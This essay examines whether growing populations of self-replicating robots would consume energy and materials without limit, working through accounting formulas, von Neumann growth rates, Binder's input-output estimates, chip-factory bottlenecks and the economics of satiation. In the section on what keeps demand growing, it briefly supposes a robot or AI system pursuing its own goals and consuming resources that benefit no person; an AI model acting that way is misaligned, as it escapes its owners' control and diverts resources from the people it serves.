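# Would growing robot populations consume resources without bound? The evidence from energy and computing trends

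## What the claim says and how to test it

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself, either from ready-made parts or from raw materials. No factory yet does this without people, but mathematicians, engineers and economists have discussed the idea since the 1940s because such machines would multiply as living things do. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now expect robots to replicate collectively, by running the mines, power plants and factories that produce more robots. They infer that a growing population of working robots would have a practically unlimited demand for energy, computing and materials.

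In 1948, before the first industrial robot, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed an abstract design for a self-replicating machine with three units. One unit builds any machine whose description it reads from a tape, another copies the tape, and a third coordinates the two. When the tape describes the machine itself, the machine produces a duplicate, including the tape. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of these early designs, points out that the theory left out fuel and energy.

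In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), published in *Scientific American*, the mathematician Edward F. Moore described a machine that would stand on the seashore, run on sunlight, extract materials from air, water and sand, and build more of its kind. Owners would harvest the machines for materials such as magnesium. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this the first known proposal to put physical self-replicating machines to practical use. Moore conceded that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler to design, but a factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas his machines would multiply. If each took a year to reproduce, one would become more than a billion in thirty years. Moore added that the machines "could not be allowed to reproduce indefinitely", since they would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

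The modern versions replace the seashore machine with an industrial economy. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, supposes that people make the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. The robots then "operate the entire supply chain", from digging minerals to running factories, to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. The machines would reproduce as a group, making parts for the machines that make parts, and no single robot would copy itself. The fullest statement is an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence,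 AI that can do whatever capable people can. The podcast's introduction refers to the machine economy's "insatiable demand for power".

### Three meanings of "without bound"

If demand is "insatiable", it never reaches satiation, the point at which people no longer want more of a good even at a low price. Demand could be insatiable without consumption growing. For example, people want more beachfront than exists, but the supply hardly changes. Shulman's wording in the 80,000 Hours interview is more guarded than the podcast's introduction. He considers what happens if people keep building solar panels, machines and computers until they can no longer do so "at an affordable enough price" to make it worthwhile. As with any investment, building stops when the next machine costs more than it brings in. How soon that happens depends on prices and returns, so it can't be determined from insatiable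 demand alone.

In an economic model, machines can create demand for resources without serving a human customer, even indirectly. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) models two populations, people and machines (AIAs are artificially intelligent agents). The number of machines in the next period equals the present number times a growth factor, which depends on how much each machine absorbs. The mathematics is the same whether the machines are described as pursuing satisfaction or simply as multiplying when they have enough resources. The model also fixes the supply of land and energy, so the machines' demand leads to competition for a fixed total. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article on Korinek's work from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, accordingly describes super-intelligent entities taking a growing share of scarce resources.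 That would leave a smaller share for everyone else, but it could happen without any growth in the total.

The claim could also mean that consumption grows exponentially until something outside the process stops it, as bacteria multiply until the sugar runs out. Moore, Altman and Forethought make this version of the claim. Testing it requires a specific growth rate, because the world economy has already grown roughly exponentially for two centuries. Doubling every year, for example, would be new. People could also choose to stop the growth before any shortage does. In a 1972 comment on Moore's plan, reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that people might strictly limit self-reproducing machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and let corals and oysters collect minerals instead.

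Literally, "without bound" means that consumption has no limit, which none of these writers believes. Moore ruled it out when he mentioned the billion machines, and Forethought accepts that the Earth can carry only so many robots. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates that capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would come close to the most energy use the planet can sustain, because it must radiate the waste heat away. That would give each living person about a million watts, compared with about a thousand now. If robots and computers used as much power as human bodies and brains, a million watts would run 10,000 human-sized robots or 50,000 computers each equal to a brain. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times more energy, which is still finite.

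The argument is about whether demand would stop growing on its own and, if not, how quickly consumption could rise. The upper limit on consumption matters mainly in combination with the speed of growth, because going from a thousand watts per person to a million takes only about ten doublings.

### Power, energy and doubling time

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, or joules per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a machine drawing one kilowatt (1,000 watts) uses in an hour. A human body runs at about 100 watts, so it uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. For countries and industries, a more convenient unit is the terawatt-hour, which is a billion kilowatt-hours. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average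 power of 55 gigawatts (billion watts).

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every period. Moore's machines, starting from one and doubling every year, number about a thousand after ten years, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. Half of the billion appear in the final year. After twenty-five years there are only 34 million, about 3% of the thirty-year total, so an observer then could easily think the limit was far off.

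The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, so a population that grows at a steady 10% a year doubles in 6.9 years. The formula assumes continuous growth, in which robots finished in January are helping to build others by June. A population that doubles in exactly one year therefore has a growth rate of 0.69, not 1.

### An accounting formula

One line of bookkeeping connects the number of robots with the power they need:

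**Total power = N × [p + (g + d) × e]**

- **N** is the number of robots.
- **p** is the average power that each one draws, for its body and for the computing that controls it, wherever the computer stands.
- **e** is the energy it takes to build one robot, from raw material to finished machine.
- **g** is the yearly growth rate of the population.
- **d** is the share of robots that wears out each year.

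Each year the owners must build (g + d) new robots for every existing one to cover growth and replacement. Multiplying by e gives the energy spent on construction per existing robot per year, and dividing by 8,760 hours converts kilowatt-hours a year into kilowatts. The formula alone is not a prediction, and its result depends on what e includes. If the population has to build its own factories, mines and power plants as it grows, e must include a share of the energy used to build them, and it could be several times the energy used to build the robot alone.

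Suppose, with made-up round numbers, that each robot draws 1 kilowatt, takes 20,000 kilowatt-hours to build and lasts about ten years, so that d is 0.10. If the population stays constant, replacement adds 0.23 kilowatts per robot, for a total of 1.23. If the population doubles every year, construction adds 1.8 kilowatts per robot, more than the robot uses to work, for a total of 2.8. When growth stops, demand for power falls by more than half even though every robot keeps working. Power use measured during a boom would therefore overstate what a stable population needs.

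Each symbol in the formula involves a separate dispute. The maximum g depends on how fast factories and robots can reproduce themselves. If owners stop wanting more robots, N levels off, g falls to zero, and power is needed only to run and replace the existing ones. The design of robots' bodies and computers determines p, and better chips and software can lower the computing part. Durability determines d, while e depends on manufacturing methods and ore quality, since poorer ore takes more energy to mine and refine. Total power, on the left-hand side, cannot exceed what generators can supply or, in the long run, what the Earth can shed as heat. Data centres are the closest thing to a test of the whole formula, because their computing has grown while the energy per operation has fallen, and their electricity use is on record.

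The test is whether the number of robots grows faster than energy use per robot falls. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year while energy use per robot falls by a factor of 1.4. Total use then changes by a factor of 2 divided by 1.4, or 1.43, which is growth of 43% a year. After ten years there are 1,024 times as many robots, each needs one twenty-ninth of the energy, and together they use 35 times as much as at the start. The efficiency gains lengthen the doubling time of total use from one year to nearly two. To keep total use level, use per robot would have to halve every year.

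The outcome depends on g. If robot numbers grew by only 9% a year, the same gain in efficiency would cut total use by 22% a year.

Even the 43% figure overstates the effect of efficiency, because it applies the gain to everything inside the bracket. A more efficient chip doesn't reduce the energy needed to lift a crate or to smelt the aluminium in a robot's arm. If computing accounts for half of a robot's energy use and only that half becomes more efficient, total use after ten years of yearly doubling is about 530 times the starting level, instead of 35 times. Computing's share of energy use therefore matters as much as the rate at which chips improve.

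### Robot numbers today

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than in 2024.

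That rise ended a period of little growth. IEA analysts, working from older data, described installations as relatively stable, at 550,000 in 2024. (Another passage in their report gives 55,000, which must be an error, because an 11% rise to just over 600,000 implies at least 540,000 in 2024.) China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before, while installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year.

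The stock rose by about 410,000 robots in 2025, so about 190,000 of the new robots replaced old ones. These figures put g at roughly 9% and d at roughly 4%. At this pace the stock doubles in eight years, a little slower than the last doubling, which Forethought estimates took six years. To double the stock in one year, manufacturers would have to deliver more than eight times as many robots as they did in 2025. Robots' energy use is still modest. If each robot drew one kilowatt, a placeholder value, 5 million robots would draw 5 gigawatts, about a tenth of what data centres use.

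Most of these machines are very different from the robots in the claim. IFR follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" programmable in three or more axes. The typical example is a factory arm that can weld a car body but cannot drive a truck to a mine. Professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing lines, are a smaller but faster-growing group. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of those move goods.

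Altman and Elon Musk both have humanoid robots in mind, and Musk's company Tesla is developing one named Optimus. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla's Robots, Calls AI 'Supersonic Tsunami'* reported that Tesla's target was to produce a few hundred Optimus units by the end of 2025. In the same article, Musk guesses that the market will eventually reach 20 billion humanoids. That is 4,000 times the present stock of industrial robots, or twelve doublings, which would take twelve years at one doubling a year and ninety-six years at the 9% growth of 2025.

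## How fast robots could build more robots

The number of industrial robots in factories grew by 9% in 2025, and people did much of the work of making and installing the new ones. If robots did all of it, growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines. A robot contains steel, copper, motors, batteries and chips, so a plant that could assemble a million robots a day would soon run out of parts unless its suppliers expanded too. For the number of robots to double every year for many years, the output of mines, steelworks, machine-tool makers, chip factories and power plants also has to double every year, because each supplies the others and each wears out.

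### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate it before he designed his self-replicating machine of 1948.

The rate is easiest to derive for an economy that makes a single all-purpose good. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, *b* the stock of equipment behind each unit of yearly output, and *d*, as before, the share of equipment that wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, each unit of output goes to materials, replacements or new equipment:

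**1 = a + (d × b) + (g × b)**

Solving for the growth rate gives:

**g = (1 − a) / b − d**

Suppose production uses up 40% of output, each unit of yearly output requires one unit of equipment, and 10% of equipment wears out each year. Then the growth rate g is 0.5, and the economy doubles in 1.4 years. The formula has no term for new inventions because an economy that can make its own workers grows by making more of everything it already has.

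With many industries, lists and tables take the place of the single numbers:

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here x is the output of each industry, A is the materials each industry buys from the others, D is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B is the stock of equipment. The solution is a growth rate and a mix of industries that lets every industry grow at that rate without running short of supplies.

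A simple example is an economy with only steelworks and machine factories, both of which use the same kind of machine. In a steelworks, one machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. In a factory, one machine builds four new machines a year, each from 15 tonnes of steel. A new machine therefore takes 0.75 machine-years of steelmaking (15 divided by 20) and 0.25 machine-years of assembly, or one machine-year altogether. So 1,000 machines can build 1,000 more in a year, with 750 making 15,000 tonnes of steel and 250 turning it into machines. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, g is 0.9 and the doubling time is about nine months.

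In this economy, growth depends more on the speed of the steelworks than on the speed of the factories. Doubling the speed of the steelworks raises g from 0.9 to 1.5. Doubling the speed of the factories raises it only to 1.04, and even instant assembly would raise it only to 1.23.

### A calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated the Von Neumann rate for the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He covered 398 industries and took the materials each one needs from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which show how much each industry buys from every other. Data on each industry's equipment and buildings, and how fast they wear out, came from other official statistics. He added public roads, water systems and power utilities, which brought the total capital stock from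 $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He assumed that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that machines replace every worker.

Forecasters have used such tables successfully before. Binder (2026) recalls in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a plainer account for general readers, that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was looking only five years ahead, and the economy in Binder's calculation has a very different make-up from today's, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

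Each robot body in the calculation costs $30,000 and, because it works nearly round the clock, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. Its "brain" sits in a data centre, which rents out computing to other industries. Binder follows a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that 1 PFLOP/s (a million billion operations per second) is plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips supplies about 30 PFLOP/s and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server running continuously can do the thinking of about 130 workers.

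Binder then compares four levels of factory use. "Current" use is how plants actually operate, and "full production" means that no machine stands idle during the hours a plant already works. In "emergency" use, plants run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. "Round the clock" means they never stop. He expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between emergency and round-the-clock use. The table gives the yearly growth rate as he adds costs one at a time.

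| | Current | Full production | Emergency | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all these costs | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

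At these prices, replacing workers with robots hardly slows growth, because robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of output. If robot bodies and the computing for each worker both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at current use would fall from 0.56 to 0.33, and the economy would double in 2.1 years. These figures leave out mining costs and delays.

The allowance for costlier mining and energy doubles the equipment that mines and oil and gas fields need. It covers worse ores and part of the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but it may be too small. When Binder models a complete switch to electricity at costs projected for 2030, the rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Both rates are below 0.59 even before counting any construction delay. The August article therefore puts the doubling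 time of an economy that gives up fossil fuels "closer to two years than one".

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. Suppose that capital would grow at rate r if new equipment started work at once, but it starts after a delay of L years. The equipment that starts work today then comes from the smaller economy of L years ago, so the actual growth rate g solves the equation g = r × e^(−gL), where e is about 2.718. A six-month delay cuts a growth rate of 0.5 per year to 0.41, a loss of less than a fifth, but it cuts a rate of 2 per year to 1.13, a loss of more than two fifths.

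In the table, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders add materials gradually, he estimates the average wait at about half the construction time, so a six-month wait means a building takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average wait were two years for structures and zero for equipment, the 0.79 rate would fall to 0.49.

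Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to see whether the United States is a special case. He used coarser tables that cover 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures appear faulty. The figures for the other sixteen range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the US figure from these tables. This makes it less likely that the US result comes from an error peculiar to American statistics. The comparison doesn't show whether machines could replace the workers, because the calculation assumes that they do in every country.

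### The changeover from today's economy

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, suppose 750 of the 1,000 machines start in the factories and 250 in the steelworks, and nobody can move them. The steelworks make only enough steel for 333 new machines a year, so most of the factories stand idle, and the number of machines at first grows by 23% a year instead of 90%. If all the new machines go to steelmaking, the first doubling takes about 1.4 years, nearly twice as long as in the balanced economy.

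In Part 2 of his series, Binder calculates the same kind of adjustment for 71 US industries. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, and consumers keep what they have today. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already large and power plants take a lot of equipment to build. At current levels of factory use, the first three doublings of utility output take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. At emergency levels of use, they take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years.

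With realistic construction delays, the first doubling at emergency use takes about four years instead of 2.4. If some of the output also goes to consumers, Binder's most plausible range is four to five years, and his more cautious combinations of assumptions stay under seven. The number of robots passes 20 million, four times today's stock of industrial robots, in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a check, Binder cites the research group Epoch AI, which examined the supply of parts for humanoid robots and found that manufacturers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

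The timeline in Part 2 starts once full automation is available, so it leaves out any years that companies spend making robots reliable or persuading investors to pay for them. But by the time such robots exist, the economy may already have shifted towards building machines and power plants, which would shorten the changeover.

### Faster production methods

Today's production methods suit expensive workers and cheap loans. Part 3 considers how owners would change those methods, using only existing technology, if labour were nearly free and equipment scarce. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

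He is most confident about the savings from removing people, since a factory without employees needs no offices, car parks or payroll department. With those savings, and with delays cut to the shortest that builders have achieved, the rate at emergency use is 0.88. Owners could also bring average plants closer to the standard of the best, use more robots in place of specialised equipment, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. There is little point in paying extra for a machine that lasts thirty years if the economy doubles every year, because by then it will be a billion times larger. All four changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

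Older production methods would raise the rate further. The US economy's Von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers have replaced workers with equipment. This made each worker more productive but increased the equipment needed per tonne of steel. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five. For 97 industries whose products he could compare across the decades, Binder calculated the rate using the cheapest method from any of five years. Combined with the savings from removing people, better management and less durable equipment, this brings the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

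The evidence for these figures is weaker than for the one-year doubling. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, and Binder notes that no measurements support these estimates. The figures for replacing equipment with labour rest on studies of small changes in wages, which he extrapolates to a fall of over 90%. He also did not recalculate the effect of depleted ores and fuels for the new methods. The 0.88 rate depends on fewer guesses and gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

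### From one year to days or weeks

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar starting speed with much simpler arithmetic. They estimate that once robots can build robots without people, the number of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling.

One of its two methods compares what factories produce with what they own. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently a mistake). If all that value consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

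The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back its $100,000 construction cost in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over many years of production. A robot population that doubles within months would need new factories immediately, and hurried construction costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

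The note's agreement with Binder offers limited reassurance, because the note credits him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, which is a one-industry version of his own calculation. The note's conclusions also vary, from about one year in the main text to "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix.

Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the total number made, to estimate how fast later doublings of the robot population would be. In the industries they list, cumulative production usually has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and in the economy as a whole it has to double three times. They settle on one to five doublings for robots and assume that when a robot costs half as much to make, the robot population grows twice as fast.

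Suppose, under this assumption, that the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. After 21 doublings, which take just under six years in total, there are two million times as many robots, and the next doubling takes less than three days. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would grow beyond any limit as the end of the sixth year approached. The rule must therefore fail at some point, but we can't tell from past learning curves when.

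Davidson and Hadshar's own extrapolation has the same problem. They follow the learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at which point there would be about a billion times as many robots as the number of humanoids produced so far. The cautious version gives doubling times of a few days, and the middle version gives a few hours. The most aggressive version gives less than a second, which no physical factory could achieve.

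Comparisons with living things give a more sensible limit. Under good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build complex machines. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones, and the same may be true of machines. An engineer who commented on Part 3 calculated that a self-copying machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most of its processes would run five times as fast. He excluded ovens and electric motors, which don't speed up when made smaller.

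Animals show that a complex, mobile body with a brain can reproduce within weeks. But they do so at moderate temperatures, without smelting metal or making chips, and they eat food in which other organisms have already assembled most of the molecules. Davidson and Hadshar give "days or weeks" as an upper bound on the speed of growth, reached only after the development of nanotechnology, machinery that builds at a very small scale. They also warn that any one kind of equipment that improves more slowly than the rest could hold the others back. Growth within days or weeks would require a technology that nobody has designed, while the one-year estimate is for machines that mostly exist already.

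### Chip factories

Advanced chips are the product most likely to delay the rest. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, chip factories can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024. The machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns also come from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands.

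An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that robots would do little to speed up chip production. ASML produces about 65 EUV machines a year. (The post twice gives this number per quarter, but its detailed discussion of ASML uses the yearly figure.) Each machine costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A new factory then needs a year or two of trial production to reduce defects. A wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change at one step may cause faults hundreds of steps later. AI can analyse the results faster, but only after the wafers have been processed. Robots would have little to do inside the factory because specialised machinery already does everything except maintenance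 and repair.

The engineer estimates that capable robots and AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would together raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Even at 18.2%, capacity would take about four years to double. If each robot needed a fixed amount of advanced chips, the robot population could not keep doubling every year for long, no matter how fast steel production grew.

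Binder answered a similar objection in the comments on his first post by arguing that chips are a small part of the equipment in his economy, so owners can make up for slower construction of chip factories by building more of them. He was describing an economy already arranged for growth, not one that starts with today's chip factories. He added that he had not studied this in detail and that there might be a bottleneck hidden in one of his larger industries. Part 3 later gave chip factories their own delays, including about 90 days to make an advanced wafer, which AI shortens to a third. With separate delays for every industry, the overall rate was 0.68, compared with 0.63 using the simpler method.

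This is only a partial answer. Even when something makes up a small share of the cost, money can't always buy more of it quickly, as ASML's order book shows. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that American industry could produce the EUV machines and advanced chips it now imports. The amount of computing required is also very uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the human brain spans a factor of 10,000, but in his pessimistic case Binder tests only a tenfold increase. He concedes that a thousandfold increase could slow growth considerably, though he thinks falling computing costs would soon remove the problem.

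The engineer's figures cover only the next two or three years, and the post calls them "ultimately a guess". Scarcity may also have more to do with skilled labour than with physics. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* makes this point about the magnets in hospital scanners, which are expensive because the cost of a great deal of skilled work is spread over a few units. AI could do that work cheaply. Better software could also let the same chips run more robots. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. If that held for robots, chip capacity growing by 18% a year could support a robot population that more than doubled annually.

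Manufacturers seem to be responding to demand. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, reported that ASML planned to expand its capacity and that TSMC had outlined another major round of factory building. But *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, projects that production of EUV machines will rise only from about 70 a year to about 100 by 2030, far short of doubling every year. Chip supply could therefore delay the first few doublings of the robot population, but it is unclear whether it would lower the growth rate after that.

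### Robot prices and full automation

Binder's case with tenfold costs still gives a doubling in about two years, although today's robots look like poor evidence for an industrial explosion. Installations of industrial robots hardly grew for several years before rising 11% in 2025, and Binder puts the current price of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, close to the price in his tenfold case. Prices are also falling. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

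Slow sales of factory arms are weak evidence about robots that can work out a task for themselves. Engineers have to program each arm's movements in advance, which has often cost too much to be worthwhile. Good control would make arms worthwhile for more tasks. For decades, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. AI-controlled robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Running a mine or repairing a steelworks without human help is a much larger undertaking, and Binder assumes that robots can do it. Grilo (2026), in a post on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concludes that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

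Automation could also stop with a few tasks still left to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain with "weak links", in which the tasks that improve most slowly limit total output. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed in their model of past growth, productivity grows far more slowly, even though the machines doing those tasks keep improving. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) had already listed production bottlenecks and the pace of automation among nine arguments against explosive growth.

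Binder replies that if people still have to do, for example, one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. This works only if nearly everyone can learn the remaining work and wants to do it. If the remaining task were repairing EUV machines, few of the freed workers could help, and labour would run short much sooner.

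Most economists expect far smaller effects from AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1% to US gross domestic product (GDP) over ten years. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if machines replaced every worker. Binder's own calculation, though, is not evidence that this replacement will happen.

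The forecasts also measure different things. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made machines and materials in enormous quantities, the prices of those goods would collapse, and people might spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce, such as land or the company of other people. GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of robots, but electricity and steel use would still follow physical output.

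## What would keep demand growing

An economy in which robots build robots could double every year or two, but only if someone wants what it produces. A robot used as a tool, like a lorry or a lathe, uses energy because its owner expects to gain from its work, so demand stops growing when owners have no use for more machines. But a robot or AI system that pursues its own goals might keep using resources even if no person gained from it. Companies already sell "AI agents" that carry out tasks for customers, and these count as tools here as long as they do what their owners want.

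### What owners would want

Economists usually assume that people will always want something more. *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that "human wants are virtually unlimited". This premise hardly matters for the first few doublings of output, because so many people are poor. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman put the Earth's limit close to a million watts per person, ten doublings above today's thousand. If energy use rose in proportion to output, giving everyone that living standard would take about a third of those ten doublings.

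The habits of the very rich suggest that some people would use the rest. A large business jet burns roughly 1.3 tonnes of fuel an hour, or about 15 million watts, so someone who flew in one for an hour and a half a day would average about a million watts. Most people might not want to fly that much even if it were free.

Demand for any single good does level off, but it can grow a great deal first. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much of it. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) estimated that light use per person in the United Kingdom still rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000. If demand for robots' work followed the same path, it would double more than twelve times.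 The energy used for lighting rose much less than light use, because lamps became far more efficient.

People also find new things to want. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, which earlier generations never imagined. Some of these take far more energy than others, so we can't predict energy use from the number of wants alone. Extra income may also go into land and other scarce things. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which income from assets adds to demand for a good in fixed supply. Bidding up the price of a house in central London uses no electricity, so spending could keep rising after asset owners' demand for resources had stopped growing.

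Satiation could even make an automated economy shrink. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so nobody has a reason to build more machines.

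Imas also gives a numerical example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. Before automation, workers receive 60% of all income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar and save 38. They also buy a basic amount of goods, set at 38, whatever their income. Total output is this basic amount divided by the share saved, or 38 / 0.38 = 100. Automation cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, which raises the share saved to 76.5%. Lower prices raise the basic amount only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

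The fall depends on this version's assumption that owners' savings disappear. If owners invested them, orders for new machines could replace the missing consumer demand, but Imas calculates that investment would have to exceed half of output. He thinks this is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in, which robots that build robots might provide. Imas doubts that output would shrink, partly because people would develop new wants and partly because governments would probably step in first, for example by giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund.

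### How much owners would reinvest

People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder says this is because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would fill those jobs, so owners could profit by reinvesting for as long as returns stayed high.

High returns still depend on someone buying the output. If a mine exists only to supply factories that make mining machines, its owner never gets anything from it. Owners who reinvest must either plan to consume more later or value the machines for another reason, such as the power the machines give them.

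In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save if it invests only for the sake of later consumption. Suppose that owners give up some goods today and reinvest them at a yearly return *r*. They will have more goods next year, but those goods will be worth less to them for two reasons. People are impatient, which lowers the value of future goods by a rate *ρ* (rho) each year. They will also be richer by then, so an extra unit will matter less. If consumption grows at rate *g*, this second effect lowers the value by *θ* × *g* a year, where *θ* (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Owners have saved enough when the return just makes up for both losses, so that r = ρ + θg. Rearranging gives the growth rate:

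**g = (r − ρ) / θ**

Doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more unit if theta is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if theta is 2. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate possible with full reinvestment, as the return. When factories run at emergency levels, allowing for consumption cuts growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years. When they never stop, it cuts growth from 0.95 to 0.57 a year and lengthens the doubling time from nine months to 1.2 years. These results fit an impatience of about 0.10 a year and a theta of about 1.5, since (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5 is 0.57.

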